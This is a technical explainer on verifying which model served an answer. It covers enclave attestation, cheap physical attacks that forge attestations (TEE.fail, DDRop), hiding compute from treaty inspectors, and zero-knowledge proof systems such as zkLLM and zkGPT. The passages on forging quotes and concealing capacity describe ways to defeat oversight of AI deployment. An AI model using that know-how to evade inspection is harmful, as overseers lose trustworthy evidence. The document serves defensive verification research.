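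If the verification service gives a false result, the customer accepts a machine that may be running any software. A cloud company that runs the service has little reason to falsify a result for a reseller who rents its servers. It has more reason when it sells the model itself, because it is then checking evidence about its own conduct.

Chip vendors also run verification services. NVIDIA offers one that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. NVIDIA says this check typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to requests after that. But if someone breaks into the machine an hour later, it still counts as verified.

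### Physical custody of the machine

Until 2025, many enclave users assumed that tampering with a server's hardware required an expensive laboratory. Chuang, Seto and their co-workers cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. Three attacks disclosed in September and October 2025 brought the cost below $1,000, and a fourth followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Disclosed | Products affected | Cost of equipment |
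|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, also with DDR4 | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5, the current type; NVIDIA GPU attestation through the CPU | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 |

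All four require physical access to the server. WireTap let an attacker forge SGX attestations, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported. TEE.fail was a greater threat to customers of attested AI because it affected the confidential virtual machines in which providers run models. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, they could sign any TDX or SGX report without using an enclave. One of their forged quotes received Intel's highest grade even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

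An attack on AMD's newest server processors extracted a program's signing key from a protected virtual machine. An enclave that signs its answers holds the same kind of key.

Forging CPU attestation also let Chuang and colleagues defeat GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. The CPU's evidence is supposed to prove that the two reports belong together, so a forged CPU quote makes that proof worthless. A forger can also copy the hash of the advertised model's weights into the quote and answer from any other model.

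The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer who received a forged quote could not have detected it.

### The vendors' reply

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no firmware update can fix the weakness in current processors. A customer therefore can't screen out vulnerable machines by requiring the latest patches.

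In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects the vendors' reply. Enclaves exist so that customers don't have to trust whoever runs the computer, and whoever runs it has physical access. He writes that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclaves before moving to Apple, takes nearly the opposite view in remarks that the Ritual engineer quotes. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to avoid trusting the host, since no layer of security has ever been perfect. Glaze sees enclaves as useful because they make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data, and one whistleblower could ruin a company that cheated.

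Both views fit the evidence, but they apply to different suppliers. Glaze's argument works for a large cloud company with a reputation to lose. Schneier's objection holds for a small supplier that owns three servers and wants to win one contract, because it has much less to lose.

### What changed in 2026

Physical attacks on servers with DDR5 memory have become cheaper and harder to notice. The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) required $159 of parts, excluding labour and development, and one brief visit to the server, after which it could be carried out in software. On Intel's TDX, the researchers gave their own backdoored virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and it passed attestation. They also switched other customers' virtual machines into debug mode while the attestation still looked normal, so customers can't rely on the debug bit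 to detect the change. A stronger memory-protection setting on Intel's chips would stop the tampering with other customers' machines, but not the forgery. The researchers also interfered with protected machines on AMD's chips, but they report forged attestations only for TDX.

In research published in 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led tests of seven ways to tie an attestation to an encrypted connection. In all seven, an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine without the customer noticing. WhatsApp's system was among those affected. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes the problem to evidence that identifies the software but not the server's location. Putting the enclave's public key into the quote therefore gives less protection than it seems to if an attacker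 controls any machine that passes attestation.

In October Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and focus on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (2026) reports that Intel will support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s, so vulnerable machines will stay in use for years.

### Who holds the machine

These attacks matter more if the likely cheater has physical access to the server. In ordinary cloud use, it doesn't. A reseller in case (a) that rents a confidential virtual machine from Google controls neither the building nor the hypervisor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. To forge an attestation, the reseller would need an accomplice inside, and several people might notice,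 so few would try it for a fraction of a cent per request.

A reseller with its own server, however, can use one extracted key to sign any number of false attestations. If a cheaper model saves 0.2 cents per request, about 80,000 requests cover $159 of parts. Extracting the key also takes skill, and it turns an undisclosed saving into deliberate fraud, which will deter many resellers. But a standard Intel or AMD attestation doesn't show where the machine is, so the customer can't tell the two resellers apart from the quote alone. A customer who wants to rely on a guarded building needs separate evidence that the machine is there.

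In case (b) the supplier often owns the server, so it can extract a key once and use it in every later negotiation. The purchasing agent would receive a valid attestation quote within seconds and might disclose a price limit worth thousands of times the cost of the parts. The attestation is still some evidence that the supplier hasn't swapped models by accident or through a careless employee. It gives little more assurance than the supplier's promise if the supplier planned the fraud.

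In case (c), a developer that rents its machines from a cloud company is in a similar position to the reseller in Google's data centre. If the developer owns its data centres, it could forge attestations, though in a large service many employees might have to keep the forgery secret.

In case (d), the party under suspicion owns the machines and has months to work on them. A guarded building doesn't help, because the guards work for that party. Gloria Z describes extracting keys by physical means as fairly easy in a treaty setting, and doubts that the parties could accept relying only on vendors from one country.

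### Auditing the hardware

Gloria Z wrote the report in June 2026 during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. It argues that the main obstacle to using enclaves for governance is that outsiders can't audit the hardware.

Customers can check published software by rebuilding it and comparing the result, but nobody can do that with the processor in a server. Vendors keep their designs secret, and buyers can't see what happens in the factory or during shipping. A treaty body might send an auditor into the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. When Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, the only open-source component was the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. They could only make reasoned guesses about components their experiments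 couldn't reach.

The origin of the keys is a harder problem still, because even a chip with a published design needs a key that somebody has to create or certify. Gloria Z lists this among the problems with no settled solution. One possible solution is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny random differences between chips, so the vendor never has to install one.

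A second unsolved problem would remain even if every attestation were true. An attestation describes one virtual machine, and the operator can start another beside it that runs a forbidden model. Gloria Z works through an example with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of the capacity, the hidden part performs

$$0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15} = 10^{17}$$

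operations per second. In about 100 days it reaches $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. An inspector would have to account for nearly all of the computing in the building, and attestations of declared work can't do that.

Gloria Z still supports enclaves, mainly because companies already want them. Apple, WhatsApp and others built attested systems to sell privacy, and their customers' software already performs much of the check that an inspector would need. If a company let an inspector request attestations from all its deployments, the inspector could confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that every request passes through the agreed safety filters. Gloria Z fears that the alternative is mass surveillance in the name of safety. Gloria Z regards most of the many attacks on enclaves as ordinary engineering problems that years of testing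 can reduce, and expects AI to speed up both the attacks and the repairs.

The argument from commercial demand is persuasive for software but weaker for hardware. Customers who pay for privacy have a reason to demand public code and complete measurements, and WhatsApp's audit led to repairs that an inspector would also want. But Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by defending its product against a hostile state. The replies from Intel and AMD support this, since both companies still exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover, even though they sell enclaves to a growing market.

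Open hardware may eventually close the gap. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for security chips, and notes that some open designs already ship in products such as Chromebooks. But these components are small and far simpler than a processor that can run a large model in an enclave. The Ritual engineer describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort in which the signing chip alone is a four-year programme and the complete enclave still needs a feasibility study. An agreement that takes effect in the next few years will have to work with chips that nobody outside the vendors can fully inspect.

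### How long an attestation stays good

An attestation that was sound when the customer received it can lose its value later. Suppose a researcher stores an attested answer from March, and in September someone extracts the signing machine's key. The thief can now sign a quote that appears to date from March, with an old nonce and the hash of any model. The signatures on this forgery and on the researcher's quote are both correct, so a reader who sees both quotes cannot tell which is genuine.

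The researcher can prevent this by sending a hash of the quote in March to a public log or time-stamping service, which records the date. The record proves that the quote existed six months before the theft, so the thief can't have made it. Without such a record, a researcher who chose the nonce and received the reply in March knows the quote is that old but can't prove it to a reader.

Revocation makes the record more important. When the vendor learns of the theft, it revokes the key's certificate, and the check rejects the genuine quote along with the forgeries. A verifier with a dated record can still accept quotes from before the theft.

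A time stamp does not protect against a forgery made before the stamp. The date of a key theft is often unknown, and someone may have known how to carry out an attack before researchers published it. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, works on Intel servers that had already been on sale for years. A quote stamped in 2024 could not have been forged by someone who first learned of the attack in 2025, but it could have been forged by someone who had discovered the attack independently before the stamp. Flaws such as Fabricked cast the same doubt on older AMD reports.

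A quantum computer able to break today's signatures would have much the same effect as leaking every key at once. Intel plans to add quantum-resistant cryptography to TDX, but this will not protect quotes that its chips have already signed.

The purchasing agent in case (b) needs the attestation to hold only until the deal closes. A customer seeking a refund in case (a) may need it for weeks, and a researcher who publishes a dataset needs it for years. The inspector in case (d) may have to examine old records in a dispute with a party that has had the machines all along. Hashes of those records should go off-site as soon as the machines produce them, so that a key extracted later can't be used to alter the records undetected.

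## How a cryptographic proof of inference is made and checked

The verifier of a proof of inference checks a calculation instead of a chip's signature. A false proof is therefore just as hard to produce for a provider that owns the server, writes its firmware and knows every key inside it. Producing a proof requires far more computing than running the model alone.

The provider commits to the weights once. For each request, it runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, records the intermediate results, and proves that every step in the record follows from the steps before it. Matrix products require a different proof technique from functions such as square roots and exponentials. The provider packs the proof into a file that a verifier can check alone, without learning the weights.

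### Committing to the weights

A root hash commits the owner to a file of weights, but the owner can only use it to reveal individual blocks and prove that they belong to the file. In a proof of inference, the verifier asks questions whose answers depend on all the weights in a table, and the provider has to answer without revealing any of the weights.

In many proof systems, the provider therefore turns each table of weights into a polynomial and publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes the whole polynomial. The verifier later names a point, and the provider returns the polynomial's value there with a short proof that it agrees with the commitment. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a scheme called Hyrax. For a table of $D$ weights, the size of the commitment grows with $\sqrt{D}$ and the size of the proof for one value with $\log D$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds almost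 17 million weights, but $\sqrt{D}$ is only 4,096 and $\log_2 D$ is 24.

The same commitment works for every customer, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) computes it once in advance. The system commits to the intermediate results again for each request because they depend on the prompt.

### From decimals to whole numbers

Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. A proof needs exact arithmetic, in which an equation either holds or fails, so proof systems work in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime and every result wraps around at $p$. With $p = 11$, $7 + 8$ gives 4 and $7 \times 8$ gives 1. Many systems use fields of 128 to 256 bits, which are so large that an honest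 calculation never wraps around by accident.

zkGPT converts each number $x$ in the model to a whole number $q$ with the rule

$$x = S(q - z),$$

where $S$ is a scale and $z$ an offset that all numbers in a table or layer usually share. With $S = 0.01$ and $z = 0$, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.52 becomes 152. Their product is 5,624, in units of 0.0001. To return to units of 0.01, the provider divides by 100 and rounds, which gives 56. Without this step the numbers would grow from layer to layer until they no longer fitted in the field.

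The converted copy, which uses integers, can give slightly different answers from the model that customers normally use. The conversion was still common in 2026. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the prover that the company Attestable announced in August rounds the numbers in matrix products to integers, which Attestable describes as a temporary limitation.

### Recording the computation

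The provider runs the integer version on the prompt and keeps a record of every intermediate table. The model's architecture determines a list of equations, called constraints, that a correct record must satisfy. One constraint might be that one table equals the product of two others, and another that a number equals 5,624 divided by 100 and rounded.

The provider claims to know weights that match the commitment and a record that satisfies every constraint, starts from this input and ends with this output. If the provider had skipped a layer, its record would fail that layer's constraints.

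The verifier has to know the constraints, so Sun and colleagues assume that the architecture is public and only the weights are secret. In zkGPT, the public input is the table of numbers that the model makes from the words of the prompt, so a customer also has to confirm that this table was made from the prompt it sent.

Sending the whole record would reveal the weights, and checking it line by line would take as much work as running the model. Instead, the provider answers a few random questions about the record, which would almost certainly expose a false one.

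### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without recomputing it. Suppose a provider claims that $WX = Y$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad X = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad Y = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

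The verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $W(Xr)$ with $Yr$. With $r = (1,2)$, $Xr$ is $(17, 23)$, so $W(Xr)$ is $(63, 143)$. $Yr$ is also $(63, 143)$, so the claim passes. If the provider changes the first entry of $Y$ from 19 to 20, $Yr$ becomes $(64, 143)$ and the check fails.

The check takes less computation than the full product because it multiplies matrices only by vectors. For $n \times n$ matrices, the ordinary method of computing the product takes about $n^3$ multiplications and the check takes about $3n^2$. With $n = 4{,}096$, the check needs less than a thousandth as many multiplications.

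A false product can pass if the provider guesses $r$. Suppose it changes the first row of $Y$ to $(21, 21)$. With $r = (1,2)$, this row gives $21 + 42 = 63$, the same as the correct row. With $r = (1,3)$, it gives 84 instead of 85, and the verifier rejects the product. The verifier must therefore choose $r$ after the provider has fixed $Y$.

If the entries of $r$ are random numbers from a field of size $p$, a false $Y$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Suppose a row of $Y$ is wrong, and let $d$ be its difference from the correct row. The row passes only if $d \cdot r = 0$. Some entry $d_i$ is not zero, so once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, only one of the $p$ possible values of $r_i$ makes $d \cdot r$ zero. With $p$ near $2^{128}$, this bound is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The verifier can also draw a single random number $t$ and use $r = (1, t, t^2, \ldots, t^{n-1})$, which raises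 the bound only to $(n-1)/p$.

The verifier needs $W$, $X$ and $Y$ to run Freivalds' check. A customer of a closed model has only a commitment to $W$, and $X$ and $Y$ are usually intermediate tables that the provider also keeps secret.

### Sum-check when the verifier has only a commitment

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Each entry of a matrix product is such a sum. zkGPT builds on a version of the protocol for matrix products, which Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) introduced.

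The protocol begins by turning each matrix into a polynomial. Number the rows and columns of $W$ from 0, so that its entries are $W(0,0) = 1$, $W(0,1) = 2$, $W(1,0) = 3$ and $W(1,1) = 4$. The polynomial

$$\widetilde{W}(a,b) = 1 + 2a + b$$

gives exactly these values, and it also has a value at points outside the table, such as $(2,4)$. In the same way, $\widetilde{X}(a,b) = 5 + 2a + b$ and $\widetilde{Y}(a,b) = 19 + 24a + 3b + 4ab$. A larger matrix needs more variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. Each variable appears only to the first power, and the polynomial is called the matrix's multilinear extension.

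For matrices with $n = 2^k$ rows and columns, the rule for multiplying matrices becomes

$$\widetilde{Y}(u,v) = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^k} \widetilde{W}(u,b)\,\widetilde{X}(b,v).$$

This equation holds for every $u$ and $v$ in the field. If $Y$ is wrong in even one entry, its polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. Checking the equation at one random point is therefore enough.

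Suppose the verifier picks $u = 2$ and $v = 3$. The provider's claimed $Y$ gives $\widetilde{Y}(2,3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100$, so the provider has to show that the sum on the right is also 100. It sends the polynomial

$$g(z) = \widetilde{W}(2,z)\,\widetilde{X}(z,3) = (5+z)(8+2z) = 40 + 18z + 2z^2.$$

The verifier computes $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$, as claimed. It hasn't yet checked that $g$ is the right polynomial, so it picks another random number, say $z = 4$, and finds $g(4) = 144$. The provider must now show that $\widetilde{W}(2,4) \times \widetilde{X}(4,3)$ is 144. The two values are 9 and 16, and their product is 144.

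The false first entry, 20, would make $\widetilde{Y}(2,3)$ equal 102. The true $g$ sums to 100, so the provider would need another polynomial, such as $41 + 18z + 2z^2$, which sums to 102. But this polynomial gives 145 at $z = 4$, while the committed weights and the input still give 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the false polynomial passes the check with probability at most $2/p$.

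Larger matrices need one round for each of the $k$ variables in the sum. Write $g(b_1, \ldots, b_k)$ for the product inside the sum. In round $j$ the provider sends

$$g_j(z) = \sum_{b_{j+1},\ldots,b_k \in \{0,1\}} g(r_1,\ldots,r_{j-1},z,b_{j+1},\ldots,b_k),$$

where $r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1}$ are the random numbers from earlier rounds. The verifier checks that $g_j(0) + g_j(1) = g_{j-1}(r_{j-1})$ and picks $r_j$. In round 1 it compares the sum with the original claim instead. After the last round, it needs only the value of $g$ at one random point. For $n = 4{,}096$ there are 12 rounds, and the chance of missing an error in them is at most $24/p$. The random point $(u,v)$ adds at most another $24/p$.

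The provider can compute the product by any method, and producing the messages then takes extra work proportional to $n^2$. *Lecture 5*, a set of slides on Thaler's protocol, reports that the messages total only 288 bytes for two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, whose product has more than four million entries.

### From one layer to the next

In the small example, the verifier ends with two numbers to confirm. The provider opens $\widetilde{W}(2,4) = 9$ against the commitment to the weights. $X$ is the output of the previous layer, so $\widetilde{X}(4,3) = 16$ becomes the next claim to prove. The provider can work backwards in this way from the model's answer until it reaches the prompt.

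The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies this idea to any calculation made up of layers of additions and multiplications. *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, a post by a member of Inference Labs, explains that GKR suits neural networks because it needs commitments only at the start and end of the calculation, while older methods often need a commitment to every intermediate step.

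A proof for a real model needs some intermediate commitments, because rounding is neither addition nor multiplication. zkGPT commits to each rounded result along with the weights. The original GKR protocol also lets a step read only from the layer directly before it, so the weights of a late layer would have to pass through all the earlier ones. Qu and colleagues use a variant in which any layer can read the committed values directly.

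### Rounding, square roots and lookup tables

Today's language models are built on an architecture called the transformer. Between matrix products, a transformer applies several functions that additions and multiplications can't express exactly. Softmax turns a row of scores into shares that add up to 1. Normalisation divides a row by a measure of its spread, which requires a square root. An activation function changes each number separately, for instance by pushing negative numbers towards zero.

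Simulating these functions with additions and multiplications can take thousands of constraints for one division. zkGPT lets the provider supply the result and then proves that it is correct, which is much easier. In the rounding example, the provider claims that 5,624 divided by 100 rounds to 56. That is true exactly when

$$100 \times (2 \times 56 - 1) \;\le\; 2 \times 5{,}624 \;<\; 100 \times (2 \times 56 + 1),$$

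or $11{,}100 \le 11{,}248 < 11{,}300$. A square root works similarly. The claim that $y$ is the rounded root of $x$ becomes $(2y-1)^2 \le 4x < (2y+1)^2$. For $x = 28$ and $y = 5$, this gives $81 \le 112 < 121$.

Comparisons need another technique, because numbers in a field wrap around and have no natural order. To prove that a number lies in a range, the provider shows that its distances to both ends are small. In the rounding example, the distances are $11{,}248 - 11{,}100 = 148$ and $11{,}299 - 11{,}248 = 51$, and both appear in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 199. If the provider claimed 57 instead, the lower distance would be $-52$, which wraps around to $p - 52$, a number far too large to be in the table.

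The provider also uses a table for the exponentials in softmax. The table lists every possible input with its rounded result, and the provider proves that each input-result pair it used is in the table.

A lookup argument proves many such claims at once. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the provider's secret list is 1, 4, 4. Then for every $\beta$ at which the fractions make sense,

$$\frac{1}{\beta+1} + \frac{1}{\beta+4} + \frac{1}{\beta+4} = \frac{0}{\beta+0} + \frac{1}{\beta+1} + \frac{2}{\beta+4} + \frac{0}{\beta+9}.$$

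The left side has one fraction for each number in the list, and each numerator on the right is the number of times the provider used that table entry. If the list contained a 5, the left side would include $1/(\beta+5)$, which no choice of numerators on the right could match. The verifier tests the equation at a random $\beta$, and the provider uses sum-check to prove both sums. For a table of pairs, a random multiplier first merges each pair into one number.

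zkGPT's range checks may need tables with more than $2^{32}$ entries, which are too large to handle directly. Qu and colleagues therefore use Lasso, a protocol that splits one lookup into several lookups in small tables. For example, to show that a number has at most 32 bits, the provider can split it into two halves and look up each half in a table of 65,536 entries, so nobody has to build the full table of 4.3 billion entries.

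### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far the verifier has picked the random numbers during the proof. That would force a provider to exchange messages with every customer, and a customer couldn't convince anyone else afterwards, because an outsider wouldn't know whether the numbers had been random.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets the provider produce a proof without waiting for the verifier to send random numbers. Whenever the protocol calls for a random number, the provider hashes all its messages so far and uses the result. It can't predict the hash before fixing its messages, so it can't tailor them to the number as it could in the example with the row $(21, 21)$. The verifier recomputes each hash and checks that the provider used the right numbers.

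The hash must cover the whole claim, including the commitment, the input and the output. If it left out the output, a provider could compute the questions first and then search for a false output that passes them.

A provider working alone can also retry a false proof until it passes. Suppose each attempt has a one in a trillion chance of success. A live verifier would allow only one attempt, but with Fiat–Shamir the provider can change a message, compute the new questions and try again, and ordinary computers can make a trillion attempts. Proofs made without a live verifier therefore need a much smaller chance of error, which is one reason for using large fields.

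Some proof systems can't take this step. Qu and colleagues point to systems based on VOLE, a technique in which the provider and the verifier hold related secrets. Such a proof convinces only the verifier who took part, and the two sides exchange gigabytes of data. By contrast, zkGPT's proof is 101 kilobytes, and anyone can download and check it.

### Masking the weights

The sum-check messages don't contain the weights, but they leak information about them. In the example, the provider revealed that $\widetilde{W}(2,4) = 9$. Written out in terms of the four secret entries, that means

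$$3W_{00} - 4W_{01} - 6W_{10} + 8W_{11} = 9.$$

Three more equations from other random points would generally be enough to solve for all four weights. A real matrix has millions of weights and each proof reveals only a few equations, but a busy service answers millions of requests, which could together reveal enough equations to solve for the weights.

zkGPT can prevent the leak with masking polynomials. Before the questions begin, the provider also commits to a random polynomial $h$ and states its sum. The verifier, or the hash that replaces it, picks a random number $\rho$, and the provider runs sum-check on $g + \rho h$ instead of $g$. Every message now includes a random part that hides the contribution of the weights. The provider can't use $h$ to hide a lie, because it had to fix $h$ before it knew $\rho$.

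The provider must also mask the values it opens at the end. One method adds a term such as $c\,a(1-a)$ to $\widetilde{W}(a,b)$, where $c$ is random and secret. The term is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 1, so it leaves all the weights unchanged. But at the point $(2,4)$ the value becomes $9 - 2c$, from which an observer can learn nothing. Sun and colleagues describe the extra computation that zero-knowledge sum-check requires as negligible.

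Masking hides the weights from the verifier, but the provider still sees the prompt because it needs the prompt to run the model. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) explains that a customer can pass the proof to an auditor while keeping the prompt hidden. The auditor then sees only a commitment to the prompt.

### What the verifier does

The verifier first recomputes the hashes to get the questions. It then checks that the polynomials in each round add up, and tests the lookup equations. Finally, it checks the opened values against the commitments to the weights and the record. If any check fails, it rejects the answer.

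Sun and colleagues report that checking a proof takes one to three seconds for models of up to 13 billion weights. The verifier doesn't have to contact the provider or a chip vendor.

### Why transformers are hard to prove

Researchers first built specialised proofs for simpler networks, such as those that classify images. These networks usually apply softmax only after the last layer, so a proof can leave it out. A transformer applies softmax in every layer as part of attention, which lets each word draw on earlier ones. Softmax turns a row of attention scores into shares, and each share depends on every score in the row, so a lookup table would need an entry for every possible row.

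Size is another obstacle. One pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, involves more than 100 million multiplications, and Zhaohui Wang estimates that proving the whole pass would take more than a billion constraints. A language model also writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it.

In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) sort earlier provers into two groups. General provers compile any model into a low-level circuit. Specialised provers use protocols designed for one class of model, so they cover fewer models but can exploit the structure of large matrix products.

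*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) takes the general approach. According to the *zkml reading list* (2024), an annotated bibliography, it translates a model written in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning toolkit, into circuits for the proof system Halo2. It builds these circuits from ready-made parts for operations such as dot products and softmax, so a developer could prove an existing model's inference without designing a protocol for that model.

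### zkLLM and the softmax problem

Sun and colleagues built zkLLM specifically for language models. Earlier lookup arguments worked through their lists step by step, which wastes a GPU's ability to do thousands of calculations at once. zkLLM's lookup argument, tlookup, uses the sum of fractions shown above, and a GPU can compute the fractions in parallel.

zkAttn, the main contribution of the zkLLM paper, makes softmax provable with small tables. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row doesn't change the result of softmax. If the provider subtracts the right number, the exponentials add up to exactly 1 and no division is necessary. For example, subtracting 1.386 from the scores 0 and 1.099 gives exponentials of 0.25 and 0.75, which are the correct softmax outputs.

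Because proving directly that 1.386 is the right shift would be difficult, zkAttn checks that the shares in each row add up to 1, with an allowance for rounding. Every share gets smaller as the shift gets larger, so only the right shift passes.

The exponentials still need a table, and zkAttn shrinks it by splitting each score into digits. For a shifted score of $-3.47$,

$$e^{-3.47} = e^{-3} \times e^{-0.4} \times e^{-0.07}.$$

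Three tables with ten entries each replace one table with a thousand. Sum-check covers the matrix products before and after softmax.

### zkGPT and the cost of rounding

In zkGPT, proving that results lie in the right range takes more computation than proving the additions and multiplications, and every rounding step needs such a proof. Qu and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring steps, a technique they call constraint fusion. Normalisation, for example, computes a mean, then a variance, then a square root, and earlier systems rounded after each. zkGPT combines the formulas and rounds once, so it needs one range check instead of three. This can't increase the rounding error, because the result is the whole number closest to the exact value of the combined formula.

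Merging doesn't always help. For example, the rounding step before a lookup in the exponential table has to stay, because the lookup needs a whole number as its input. Qu and colleagues worked out rules for which kinds of steps are worth merging, and the system applies them automatically.

Another technique, circuit squeeze, makes better use of many-core processors. The provider has already committed to the rounded results, so a proof about layer 10 doesn't have to wait for one about layer 9. zkGPT places these checks side by side and proves them together. It also speeds up sum-check for matrix products. Because the converted weights are small numbers, it can compute their possible multiples in advance and replace most multiplications in the large field with additions.

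zkGPT replaces GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, with a simpler formula that is easier to prove. The proof is sound for the model with the new formula, so the provider has to run that version.

### DeepProve and whole answers

A customer wants a proof that covers the complete answer. Proving each token separately would repeat a lot of computation. If the provider processed the whole text again for every new token, a 1,000-token answer would involve about 500,000 token positions. Models avoid this repetition by storing earlier results in memory, but proving that every read from memory was correct also takes a lot of computation.

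*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) avoids both problems by proving that the finished sequence is correct instead of retracing how the model wrote it. This is possible because a transformer, in one pass over a finished text, predicts the token at every position using only the tokens before it. If the model is set to always choose the most likely token, the proof needs to show that each token in the answer is the one predicted at its position.

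DeepProve, developed by Lagrange, combines sum-check with lookup arguments and covers all the operations in GPT-2 and Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Supporting Gemma 3 required new components, including one for rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position as a rotation. Lagrange's *engineering updates* also describe a single layer type that handles many forms of matrix product, and a design that spreads the work over several machines.

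Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first efficient system for proving complete answers. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as a proof of particular components, such as softmax. Sun and colleagues, however, present zkLLM as proving the entire inference process. Under either description, zkLLM does not prove a long answer written token by token, as DeepProve does.

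### OpenLLM and proofs in parts

New models often change a few components and keep the rest. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides inference into small reusable operations and gives each its own non-interactive zero-knowledge proof. A developer can combine these proofs into one for a new architecture, much as ZKML's parts combine into circuits.

Separate proofs have to be joined securely. Otherwise a provider could prove layer 5 correctly on numbers that layer 4 never produced. In NanoZK, which proves each layer separately, the provider commits to the numbers that pass between neighbouring layers and links these commitments in a chain of hashes. The verifier checks that each layer's proof ends with the same value that the next one starts with. It also checks that every layer used weights under the same published root hash.

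Joining the proofs raises the risk of error only slightly. For a model with 32 layers, Zhaohui Wang calculates a total chance of about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ that a false result passes. That figure applies only if the verifier checks every layer.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) describes a method that splits large matrices into small segments and proves the computation on each one. It then merges the proofs in pairs, replacing each pair with a new proof that both are valid, until a single proof remains. The size of this final proof doesn't depend on the size of the model. Wang applied the method to DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights.

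This system checks matrix products with a single equation instead of sum-check. It multiplies the entries of $Y$ by successive powers of a random number $z$ and adds the results. For the $Y$ in the earlier example and $z = 2$, the total is $19 + 44 + 172 + 400 = 635$. Combining the columns of $W$ and the rows of $X$ with matching powers gives $13 \times 17 + 18 \times 23$, which is also 635. The provider can prepare the part of the proof about the weights once and reuse it for later requests.

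### What the proofs assume

Sum-check with a live verifier needs no cryptographic assumptions, so even a provider with unlimited computing power can't beat its error bound. But the full proof also assumes that nobody can open the commitment to different weights. Someone who could do that could pass every check with the wrong model.

Some commitments need a trusted setup. Somebody picks a secret number, publishes values calculated from it, and destroys the secret. Anyone who kept the secret could produce proofs of false statements that verifiers would accept. The theft of a chip vendor's root key poses a similar danger. Groth16, a widely used proof system with very short proofs, needs a new setup for every circuit. PLONK with KZG commitments needs only one setup for all circuits up to a given size, and new participants can add their own randomness to it. If at least one participant destroys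 their share, nobody knows the secret. An inspector and an inspected state could therefore run the setup together without trusting each other.

Hyrax, which zkLLM uses, and the inner product argument (IPA) in NanoZK need no secret setup. They rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers can't solve at the sizes in use. A large quantum computer could solve it, which would let a provider open an old commitment to new weights and so prove that a different model had produced an answer. It would also break KZG and Groth16. A proof reliably time-stamped before such computers existed would keep its value. The secrecy of the weights is less at risk, because Hyrax-type commitments contain enough randomness to hide the weights even from a quantum computer.

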